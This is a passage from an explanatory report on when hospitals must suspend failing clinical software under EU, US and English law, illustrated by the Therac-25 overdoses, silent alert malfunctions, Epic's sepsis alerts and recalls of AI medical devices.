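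During an investigation, providers must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule applies to providers, but a hospital that hastily deleted or reinstalled the software could destroy the same evidence. Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. Disconnecting the software from the list while preserving the installed version and its logs would serve both purposes.

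For medical devices, however, most of this reporting goes through the device-reporting system. When an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73(10) limits incident notifications under the AI Act to infringements of fundamental rights, to avoid reporting the same event twice. A death caused by the head-scan software would go through the device-reporting system, while an AI Act report would cover something like a tool that unlawfully discriminated against a group of patients. It is less clear whether the limit also narrows the hospital's own duty under Article 26(5) to tell the provider, but the hospital loses little by doing so anyway.

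### When the European rules start to apply

High-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), there are now two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use in Annex III
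- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates for the duty to suspend. Hospitals may still come across the old one. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, gave August 2026 because it appeared a month before the amendment. Its account of what hospitals must do is still useful, since the amendment left the wording of Article 26 alone. It also cites an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for their obligations, and notes that breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

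Most clinical AI is likely to fall under the later date, because software that helps to diagnose or treat patients usually counts as a medical device. The main exception is emergency triage. Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients, as Osborne Clarke notes. The Commission's draft classification guidelines also address emergency triage, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Under the draft, a system with several modules may count as a single system, so one emergency triage module could make the whole system high-risk. Annex III also includes AI that public authorities use to decide eligibility for public services such as healthcare, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains, but that concerns access to benefits more than the running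 of a ward.

The head-scan software may or may not count as an emergency triage system. It sorts scans from the emergency department and determines who waits, which looks like triage, but it ranks images for radiologists, and a nurse or doctor has already assessed the patients. If it is both a medical device and an emergency triage system, the amended Act requires the provider to follow the approval procedure for devices. The Act has no similar rule for the dates. Read literally, it applies the earlier date to anything Annex III covers, so a cautious hospital would prepare for December 2027.

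Many tools now in use may be entirely exempt from the Act. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, so the exemption covers the hospital's duty to suspend as well as the provider's duties. According to a recital to the amending regulation, the exemption applies to the type and model rather than to each copy. If the provider lawfully sold one copy before the date, a hospital could buy another years later and still be exempt, provided the design had not changed.

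In the head-scan case, the scanner update changes the images but not the software's design. If the hospital's software predates August 2028 and counts only as a medical device, the failure would therefore not bring it under Article 26(5). Oddly, the duty might begin only when the provider redesigned the software to fix the problem.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. This may or may not cover public hospitals, because the Act does not define "public authority". The definition of a deployer mentions a "public authority, agency or other body", which suggests that not every public body is an authority. Article 27, on assessing effects on fundamental rights, uses the broader phrase "bodies governed by public law", which Parliament and the governments could have used here too. But a hospital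 that a regional government runs as part of its own administration is hard to separate from the authority that runs it. It is also unclear whether radiology software sold to both public and private hospitals is "intended" for public authorities. A public hospital would be unwise to rely on being exempt after 2030.

The Commission can limit some of the provider's duties for AI in products, including those in Article 14, where product law gives equal or better protection. It must adopt these limits by August 2027. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the stop function for a medical device may end up depending on device law while the hospital's duty to suspend use stays in the AI Act.

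Article 73, which contains the reporting rules, lies outside the postponed chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are inside that chapter, so it is difficult to see which systems the reporting duty could cover before those rules take effect.

### What European device law requires meanwhile

Until then, the main EU law on these tools is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since 2021. It relies mostly on the manufacturer, who must monitor devices after sale, report serious incidents and carry out any corrective action. The reporting deadlines are the same 15, ten and two days, but here the two-day limit applies to a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer uses a field safety notice to tell hospitals to stop using a device or install a correction.

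The regulation requires member states to encourage and enable health professionals, users and patients to report incidents, but it does not oblige hospitals to report them. National law may go further. Germany requires professional users to report suspected serious incidents, and it forbids operating a device with defects that could endanger patients. That prohibition is already in force, and in practice it works much like a duty to suspend for German hospitals.

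Hospitals that build their own tools have a more direct duty. The regulation lets a health institution make and use its own devices only if, among other conditions, it reviews experience from clinical use and takes all necessary corrective action. If the hospital's own engineers had written the head-scan software, the hospital would already be responsible for correcting it.

### The American hospital's duty of care

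American law has no general equivalent of Article 26(5). A hospital that left a dangerous process running would mainly risk a negligence claim, and state courts decide most of those.

The Illinois Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* did much to establish that a hospital owes patients duties of its own. Dorrence Darling, 18, broke his leg playing college football, and a doctor at the hospital put it in a plaster cast. Over the following days his toes became swollen, dark and cold, and surgeons at another hospital eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee. The court held that the jury could find the hospital itself negligent, for instance because it had too few nurses able to recognise the deterioration and report it to the administration and the medical staff. News of the radiologists' late bleeds could fail to reach the hospital's managers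 in the same way.

In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court set out the hospital's duties more systematically. Linda Thompson, who was taking a blood-thinning drug, came to the hospital after a car accident and later suffered a bleed in the brain that left her paralysed on one side. The court held that a hospital must:

- use reasonable care to maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment
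- select and retain only competent physicians
- oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls
- adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies to ensure the quality of care

The first and last duties fit an automated process well. Software that sets the order of a reading list is arguably equipment, and a hospital with no procedure for a failing tool arguably lacks an adequate policy.

The court also required that the hospital knew of the defect or procedure that caused the harm (actual knowledge) or should have known of it (constructive knowledge). This partly resolves the foreseeability problem, because the hospital need not have foreseen the fault when it approved the software. It has actual knowledge on day 20, and may have had constructive knowledge from day 7 if a reasonable hospital would have kept the weekly count. *Thompson* is therefore stricter than a rule that applies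 only once somebody reports a problem. It binds only Pennsylvania courts, although many other states recognise some form of the doctrine.

### The duty of someone who has created a danger

Another American rule fits unforeseen risks even more closely. It is section 321 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, whose summary of negligence law courts often follow. The section applies to someone who acts and then realises, or should realise, that the act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm. That person must use reasonable care to stop the risk from taking effect, even if there was no reason to expect it at the time of the act. In one of the section's illustrations, a golfer drives toward an apparently empty green and another player steps out of a bunker while the ball is in the air. The golfer did nothing wrong by hitting the ball but now has to shout a warning.

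Section 39 of the *Restatement (Third)* restates the rule that a person whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm, of a type characteristic of that conduct, must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, whether or not the conduct was wrongful. This is the civil counterpart of the rule in the English arson case about the smouldering mattress.

The rule fits the head-scan case fairly well, since a delayed diagnosis seems a characteristic risk of using software to prioritize patients. The manufacturer of the scanner might have created the danger, as the hospital could argue, but the hospital would still owe its patients reasonable care under *Darling* and *Thompson*. The Restatement rule mainly prevents the hospital from excusing itself by saying that approving the tool was reasonable at the time.

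Reasonable care is more flexible than the European duty to suspend. An American hospital that kept the software running and added a second reader could defend its choice by showing that suspending the software would have made more patients wait. But a hospital learns only afterwards, from a jury, whether its response was good enough.

No reported American decision seems to have applied *Darling*, *Thompson* or the Restatement rule to a hospital's failure to withdraw clinical AI. Such claims would be hard to bring. A patient who waited two hours for a reading would rarely know that software had set the order, and would also have to prove that an earlier reading would probably have led to a better outcome. Many negligence claims also end in confidential settlements. The lack of decisions is therefore weak evidence about whether hospitals have acted negligently. The principles are general enough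 to cover AI, but it is uncertain how a court would apply them to a falling detection rate.

### Federal rules and accreditation in the United States

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, have to meet federal conditions. One requires a hospital-wide programme that tracks the quality of care, analyses the causes of medical errors and adverse events, and takes preventive action. Another requires the hospital to maintain its facilities, supplies and equipment at an acceptable level of safety and quality. A hospital that persistently fails to meet these conditions can lose its Medicare payments. The conditions cover automated processes but don't mention them specifically, and they don't specify when a hospital must stop one.

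Federal rules on reporting device problems, in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, are more specific. A hospital must report within ten working days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must report deaths to both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. The FDA regulates software that flags urgent scans as a medical device, so these rules would cover the head-scan tool.

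Hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that has injured nobody, although the FDA encourages them to. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but they may not learn of it unless a hospital chooses to tell them. An American hospital that discovered the falling detection rate before it harmed anyone would therefore have no duty to report it under Part 803. The rule also does not require a hospital to stop using a device after a report. The FDA can order a manufacturer to tell hospitals to stop using a dangerous device, but it must first learn of the problem.

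Accreditors have begun to issue more detailed guidance. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest American hospital accreditor, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and others. It has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality monitoring, voluntary and blinded reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The guidance calls for hospitals to keep checking tools after deployment. For reporting, it refers them to confidential routes such as patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many hospitals under legal protection.

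The guidance is voluntary and not part of the accreditation standards. The two organisations planned to add practical playbooks and then a voluntary certification. Neither guidance nor certification would create a legal duty to stop a process, but both could still matter in court. In *Darling*, the jury could consider accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence, though not conclusive proof, of what a careful hospital does. A hospital that ignored widely accepted guidance on monitoring might find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to count late bleeds.

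### England's deployment standard

England has a safety standard, DCB0160, for organisations that deploy health software. It applies to NHS bodies and others that provide NHS care, while a companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. The current version of DCB0160 dates from 2018, and NHS England, which runs the health service, has been reviewing both standards. They cover health IT in general, whether or not the software uses AI.

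DCB0160 requires the hospital to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The hospital records possible hazards in a log, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and sets out in a safety case why the system is safe enough to use. After deployment it must collect and review safety concerns and incidents. If the new evidence undermines the safety case, the hospital must take corrective action and record it.

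This trigger is clearer than "reason to consider" because the hospital has written down the claim that the evidence would undermine. If the safety case for the head-scan software relied on the software missing one bleed in twenty, a count of eight in twenty contradicts it. But the trigger's clarity depends on the quality of the safety case. If the safety case said only that radiologists would read every scan, it might still be accurate after the update, even though patients were waiting much longer.

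A hospital also has to repeat the risk assessment when it modifies the software. But in the head-scan case the update was to the scanner, a separate machine, so under a narrow reading the hospital could skip the review. A careful safety officer would therefore list the scanner version in the safety case as something the software depends on.

Under the standard, corrective action might mean a warning to staff, a second reader or withdrawal of the software, depending on the hospital's risk management plan, so suspension is not always required. Regulation 12 of a separate set of regulations, from 2014, requires registered care providers to assess risks to patients, do all that is reasonably practicable to reduce them, and ensure that equipment is safe and safely used. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects providers, can enforce it, and in serious cases a breach is a crime. A hospital that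 knew about the late bleeds and could easily prevent them, but did nothing, would struggle to show that it had complied with Regulation 12.

Negligence law adds a duty that patients can enforce. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), a second twin suffered brain damage after a delay of about an hour in getting a suitably senior doctor to the delivery. The Court of Appeal held the health authority liable because its arrangements for summoning a doctor were inadequate or had broken down. A hospital can therefore be liable in English law for how it organises care, whether or not an individual clinician made a mistake.

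In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told Michael Darnley, who had a head injury, that he would wait up to four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about thirty minutes. He left after 19 minutes, later collapsed from a bleed in his head, and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the trust had a duty to take reasonable care not to give misleading information about waiting times, and that it made no difference that the receptionist had no clinical role. Silently putting a patient in the wrong place on a list is a different kind of error, because it gives the patient no information. But after *Darnley* a hospital could hardly argue that its duty of care covers diagnosis and treatment but not the management of the queue.

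England, like the United States, seems to have no judgment yet on a hospital that failed to withdraw clinical AI. An English court would ask what a reasonably competent hospital would have done once it knew, or should have known, that the software was failing. DCB0160 would probably be important evidence, much as accreditation standards were in *Darling*.

| Jurisdiction and rule | What triggers the duty | What the hospital must do | Does it bind now? |
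|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 26(5), risk | Reason to consider that a high-risk system may present more than an acceptable risk | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use | No. From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, with exemptions for older systems |
| EU: AI Act, Article 26(5), incident | A serious incident that the hospital has identified | Inform the provider immediately, then the others; 24 hours in the draft guidance | No. Same dates and exemptions |
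| EU: device law | A serious incident or a defect | Depends on national law; correct tools built in-house | Yes |
| US: negligence | A danger that the hospital knows or should know about | Take reasonable care to prevent harm | Yes, under state law, but apparently untested for clinical AI |
| US: federal hospital conditions | Errors, adverse events or unsafe equipment | Analyse causes, take preventive action and maintain equipment safely | Yes, for hospitals in Medicare |
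| US: device reporting, Part 803 | A death or serious injury to which a device may have contributed | Report within ten working days | Yes |
| US: Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Use of AI, and safety events involving it | Monitor tools and report events confidentially | No, voluntary |
| England: DCB0160 | Evidence that undermines the safety case | Take corrective action and record it | Yes, for NHS care |
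| England: Regulation 12 | A risk to patients' health or safety | Do all that is reasonably practicable to reduce it | Yes |
| England: negligence | A danger that the hospital knows or should know about | Respond as a reasonably competent hospital would | Yes, but apparently untested for clinical AI |

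## What happened when clinical automation failed in unexpected ways?

Several of these legal duties begin when a hospital knows of a danger or has reason to suspect one. In real failures, that moment has been hard to identify because the first signs looked like ordinary problems, such as a skin reaction or a nuisance alarm. The best-documented case is forty years old and involves no AI, but later failures resemble it in several ways.

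### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited released the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, in late 1982. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, and software set it up for the treatment the operator typed in. Between June 1985 and January 1987, at least six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

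To make X-rays, the Therac-25 fired electrons at a target and evened out the resulting radiation with a filter. The filter absorbed so much radiation that the electron beam had to be about 100 times stronger than for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right parts for each treatment into the beam's path. If the beam ran at X-ray strength while the turntable was in the electron position, the patient could receive an enormous dose. The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL left much of the checking to software.

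AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis because it assumed testing had already reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without explaining the figure. AECL had not foreseen how quickly operators would correct their typing. They often typed "x" for X-ray when they meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and changed it. If they did this quickly enough, one part of the program kept the beam settings from the first entry while another moved the turntable to match the correction, and nothing compared the two. Operators became that fast with practice, so the danger increased as they gained experience.

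Patients noticed the failures first. On 3 June 1985, a woman at a hospital in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, its engineers said no. Her doctors, who had never seen an overdose of that size, attributed the reddening to her disease or a normal reaction and kept sending her for treatment on the same machine. She eventually lost a breast and the use of an arm. The physicist later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical single dose of about 200.

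Seven weeks later, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed each time it stopped, as was normal practice. Malfunctions were common, and on some days a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 of one type. The patient came back three days later with burning, pain and swelling, and the clinic took the machine out of service. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch. It modified the machines and told hospitals that its analysis showed they were at least 100,000 times safer. AECL wrote to American users asking them to check the turntable by eye, but did not mention that anyone had been hurt.

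That claim helped to mislead a hospital in Yakima, Washington, where a patient developed striped burns on her hip in December 1985. The staff ruled out chemotherapy as the cause and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. In January 1986 they wrote to AECL, which replied that neither the machine nor an operator's error could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff recorded "cause unknown" and continued to use the Therac-25, which overdosed another patient in January 1987. The first patient needed skin grafts and was left with a minor disability.

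The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its radiation machine before 21 March 1986. That day the operator corrected the treatment mode from "x" (X-ray) to "e" (electron), started the beam and saw the message "Malfunction 54", which no manual in the centre explained. The display showed a dose far below the one prescribed, so she pressed the key to proceed. The video link was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she learned that something was wrong only when the patient pounded on the door. Staff used the machine for the rest of the day and shut it down for testing the next morning.

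AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the message. According to the centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, they told him that an overdose was impossible and that AECL knew of no other cases. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock, but an independent engineering firm found that the machine did not seem capable of giving one. The centre resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, the message appeared again, and a second patient said he felt fire on the side of his face. He died three weeks after his accident, and the first patient died five months after his.

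This time Hager took the machine out of service immediately and began his own investigation. The operator remembered which keys she had pressed, and she and Hager repeated the sequence until the message came back. They found that it depended on typing speed. When an AECL engineer telephoned the next day to say he could not reproduce the fault, Hager told him how fast he had to type. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

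Like Yakima, Hager's centre in Tyler accepted AECL's reassurance after its first accident. But by April Hager had much better evidence than the Yakima staff ever did. He had two injuries in three weeks with the same error message, and an operator who could repeat what she had done. Yakima had one patient, and by the time doctors decided her reaction was abnormal, somebody had thrown away the trays that might have explained the stripes. Leveson and Turner think the Yakima staff had no reason to pursue the matter, since AECL had not told them of any other incidents.

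Hager's decisions in April were still better than those in March. He stopped the machine before he knew the cause, and did not restart it when the manufacturer failed to find one. The March tests had left the injury unexplained. They showed only that the machine worked normally while the engineers were watching, and they ruled out an electric shock, the one harmless explanation anyone had offered.

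When one hospital stopped using its Therac-25, others kept using theirs. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and asked AECL for a plan to correct it, but hospitals went on treating patients while the FDA and AECL exchanged drafts. American and Canadian regulators did not have AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment until February 1987, after the second overdose at Yakima and 20 months after the accident in Marietta.

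The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class arrived. The physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen triggered the bug. Nobody was hurt, because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on. The comparison between the two machines is good evidence for an independent safeguard. But the safeguard also made the bug easy to ignore, and fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine.

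### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Any harm from a faulty reminder develops much more slowly than the injuries from the Therac-25, which took seconds, and people may not connect it with the fault. Patient-record systems use fixed rules to remind clinicians that a patient is due for a test or might need a drug. The reminders are advisory, since a clinician still has to order the test. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had developed its own record system.

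| Reminder | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | Another part of the system gave the drug a new code | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing alerts | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | Researchers charted past alerts |
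| All reminders | A software upgrade had an unintended effect | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users reported it immediately |
| Drugs to prevent clots in coronary disease | A separate drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users reported it almost immediately |

In the amiodarone case, the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still checked for 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders still appeared. New patients were not due for a reminder until they had taken it for a year. The fault therefore had no visible effect for the first year, and after that the number of reminders fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. Adam Wright, the study's lead author, discovered the fault while demonstrating the system, when the reminder failed to appear for his test patients. It had lasted more than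 three years, and staff corrected it the next day.

Conditions about the child's sex and smoking status had been added to the lead-test rule for two-year-olds, with no values filled in. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the rule could never apply. Reminders for children of one, three and four continued. In 2011 somebody removed the extra conditions without recording it, and the reminders came back. Wright's team found the gap only afterwards, by charting the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. The official change log had no entry for this rule since 2006 and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had changed, and they never established why it happened.

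Wright and colleagues estimated the number of missing and extra alerts with a statistical model of how many would normally appear on a given date, allowing for weekends. Each missing alert can't be counted as a missed test, because one child could generate several alerts in a single visit, and a doctor might order a lead test without a reminder, particularly in Massachusetts, where the law requires regular testing. The study did not measure patient outcomes. Nobody knows whether a child with lead poisoning went undiagnosed for lack of a reminder, although it is plausible over 850 days.

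Extra alerts were far easier to notice. After the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy included suggestions for a mammogram and a cervical smear. Repairs could still be slow. Although users complained about the clot-prevention alert almost at once, the teams responsible took 19 days to find and correct the fault because it was in a separate service.

The investigators were surprised that users often knew about malfunctions when the hospital's safety leaders and software developers did not. This makes it hard to say what "the hospital" knew. If a hospital knows about a fault only once staff have told someone whose job is to interpret the signs, as suggested earlier, then Brigham did not know about some faults that were common knowledge on its wards.

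A single hospital with in-house software might be unusual, so the team also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's information systems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one such malfunction, and 11 had four or more a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, nine from ongoing tests and six from reviewing performance reports. None was totally confident that their hospital would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very or not at all confident. The team recruited respondents through a professional mailing list and did not consider the sample representative. People who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to reply.

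Later studies suggest that Brigham was not an exception. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) analysed 68 cases from 14 American sites, most of which used commercial record systems. In one case, a hospital added a new brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine to its drug list but not to the rule that prompted blood tests, so patients on that brand got no reminders. Using daily alert counts from four organisations, the researchers also found faults that nobody there had known about. They had too little data to classify the cases by their effect on patients. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine more cases, all involving the way a patient takes a drug. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) reports that similar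 patterns of malfunction still tend to occur across organisations.

### The sepsis alerts that Michigan paused

The University of Michigan's hospital was much faster to stop a process that was going wrong. The hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculated a risk score from each patient's record and issued an alert when the score was high enough.

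The sepsis model's designers could not have allowed for COVID-19. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) cites the episode as an extreme example of dataset shift. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but in the spring of 2020 many patients had fevers caused by the new virus.

Nurses noticed the change and reported too many alerts. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital turned the alerts off. A committee already in charge of clinical AI made the decision, so nurses could send their complaints to people with the power to act.

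*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked the nurses' impression against records from four health systems, including Michigan's. It compared the week beginning three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week beginning three weeks after it.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | down 35% |
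| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | up 43% |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

The nurses were right that alerts had increased, but the figures do not show that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later count would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts among the other 6,634 patients would be a share of about 14%. The actual share was 21%, so the loss of healthier patients can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the increase might be false alarms, or correct warnings about people who were severely ill with COVID-19. Wong and colleagues did not test accuracy, and they suggest dataset shift only as a possibility. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts "spurious" but give no figures. Karandeep Singh of the University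 of Michigan is an author of both accounts, so they are not fully independent.

The committee's decision does not depend on the answer, because even accurate alerts can be disruptive if nurses have no time to respond, and hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection. More seriously, neither account covers what happened to patients. With an alert off, some may have received antibiotics later, while others may have received better care because nurses were interrupted less.

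The model had also been missing sepsis cases before the pandemic. Researchers tested it on Michigan's patients from 2018 and 2019 and found that it had missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, or 67%, according to a summary of press coverage by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. The researchers defined sepsis by diagnostic criteria, while Epic had used signs of treatment, which may explain part of the gap between their results and Epic's. But the hospital paused the alerts because there were too many of them, and a nurse at the bedside could hardly have noticed that most sepsis cases produced none.

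Epic has since replaced that version. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed weights in every hospital, while the second, released in November 2022, learns from each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. It ranked a patient with sepsis above one without sepsis 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the system. This is a respectable result, but there were many alerts and most were still false.

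*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study, evaluated an Epic sepsis model on hospital stays of which only 3.3% involved sepsis. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model identified 62% of the stays with sepsis and correctly gave no alert in 87.6% of those without it. Because stays without sepsis were so much more common, there were still about six false alerts for every true one. A hospital using such a model has to expect many false alerts on a normal day, which makes it harder to recognise when something has gone wrong.

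### Recalls of AI devices

Evidence about newer AI devices comes mostly from regulators' databases, which cover far more products than a case study but give much less detail about each failure. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records up to November 2024. Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled, in a total of 182 recall events. Each pairing of a recall number with a device counted as a separate event.

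Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, and 44 involved delayed or lost functions. Another 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards, so the AI is not always at fault when a device that contains it is recalled. The categories are also based on the manufacturers' explanations, which can be wrong. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a switch, but Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused it.

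About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the proportion for all devices cleared through the same American route, known as 510(k). A manufacturer using this route must show that its device is similar to one already on sale, but does not have to test it prospectively on patients. The early recalls might mean that hospitals found problems that testing should have revealed, or that manufacturers were watching new products closely. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

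Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 AI devices, likewise linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. Both studies examined FDA-authorised devices, so their samples probably overlap a great deal and the second only partly confirms the first. Neither shows that validation would have prevented a recall, because companies that test their products carefully may also design them carefully. The second study also estimated that recalls were more than three times as likely where people had used a device incorrectly, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no difference.

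A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the recall figures. That statement does not dispute them, and anyone can consult the databases that Lee and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues acknowledge other limits, such as leaving out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. The study would therefore not include a dangerous fault that a company corrected in a routine update.

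A recall does not necessarily take a device out of use, since the manufacturer may only correct it or send a warning. The 1985 Therac-25 recall was of this kind, and clinics continued to treat patients with the machine. In Lee and colleagues' data, 108 of the 182 events were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. A hospital might therefore have to decide for itself whether to keep using a device while its recall remains unresolved, which could take years.

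Recalls of AI devices are uncommon, but a hospital with many devices is likely to face one. About 8% of the devices in the study had a first recall within five years of clearance. If a hospital bought 20 newly cleared devices, each with this typical risk and independent of the others, the chance of at least one recall in five years would be about 82%.

These data don't show who first noticed the faults, and they count units of a product, not patients. The evidence on injuries comes from reports sent to the FDA. These are closer to allegations than findings, because hospitals and manufacturers must file them when a device "may have" contributed to harm. Reports could rise because a device had become more dangerous, because more hospitals were using it, or because publicity had made people more willing to report. Establishing what happened to a patient requires investigating the individual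 case, as Hager did in Tyler.

There is also little evidence about how hospitals responded to recalls. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reported the study's results and suggested that health care leaders pay closer attention to validation. That advice is sensible for a hospital choosing a device, but less helpful to one that already depends on a device and has just received a recall notice.

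### What the cases share

In the cases with enough detail to judge, the trouble often began when something around the software changed. The Therac-25's bug did no harm until operators learned to type faster. The amiodarone rule's dependence on a drug code did no harm until another team changed the code. In a third case, a virus filled the wards with feverish patients. A hospital that reviewed only deliberate changes to a tool would have missed all three of these changes.

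How long a failure lasted depended less on its severity than on whether it produced something people could see. Unwanted alerts brought complaints within days, while missing alerts went unnoticed for years, as did the sepsis cases that Epic's model failed to flag. The missed bleeds in the head-scan example are also silent failures. The Therac-25's victims knew immediately that something was wrong, but the operator's screen showed little or no dose, and staff believed the screen and the manufacturer over the patient.

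Published cases are also a skewed sample, because somebody has to notice a failure, connect it with the software, investigate it and be willing to publish. Eight of the 14 sites in the 2017 alert study were academic medical centres, which are more likely than most hospitals to have staff with the time to do this. David Bates, a co-author of the Brigham study, called the known malfunctions the "tip of the iceberg" in Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*. Official reports have had the same weakness. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study from the 1980s that found the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. Hospitals had no duty to report them at the time, so the share reported may well be higher now.

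The skew also helps make user reports look like the usual way to discover a malfunction, because a fault that no user notices seldom reaches a study. The lead-test fault began and ended with no record that anyone at the hospital had noticed it. Researchers found it only because a chance discovery about a different drug led them to look at old data. The literature probably also lacks many successes, since a hospital that catches and corrects a fault within two days has little reason to write a paper. These cases can therefore show how failures happen and how long they can last, but not how often hospitals fail to stop them.

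## How can a hospital notice a risk that nobody predicted?

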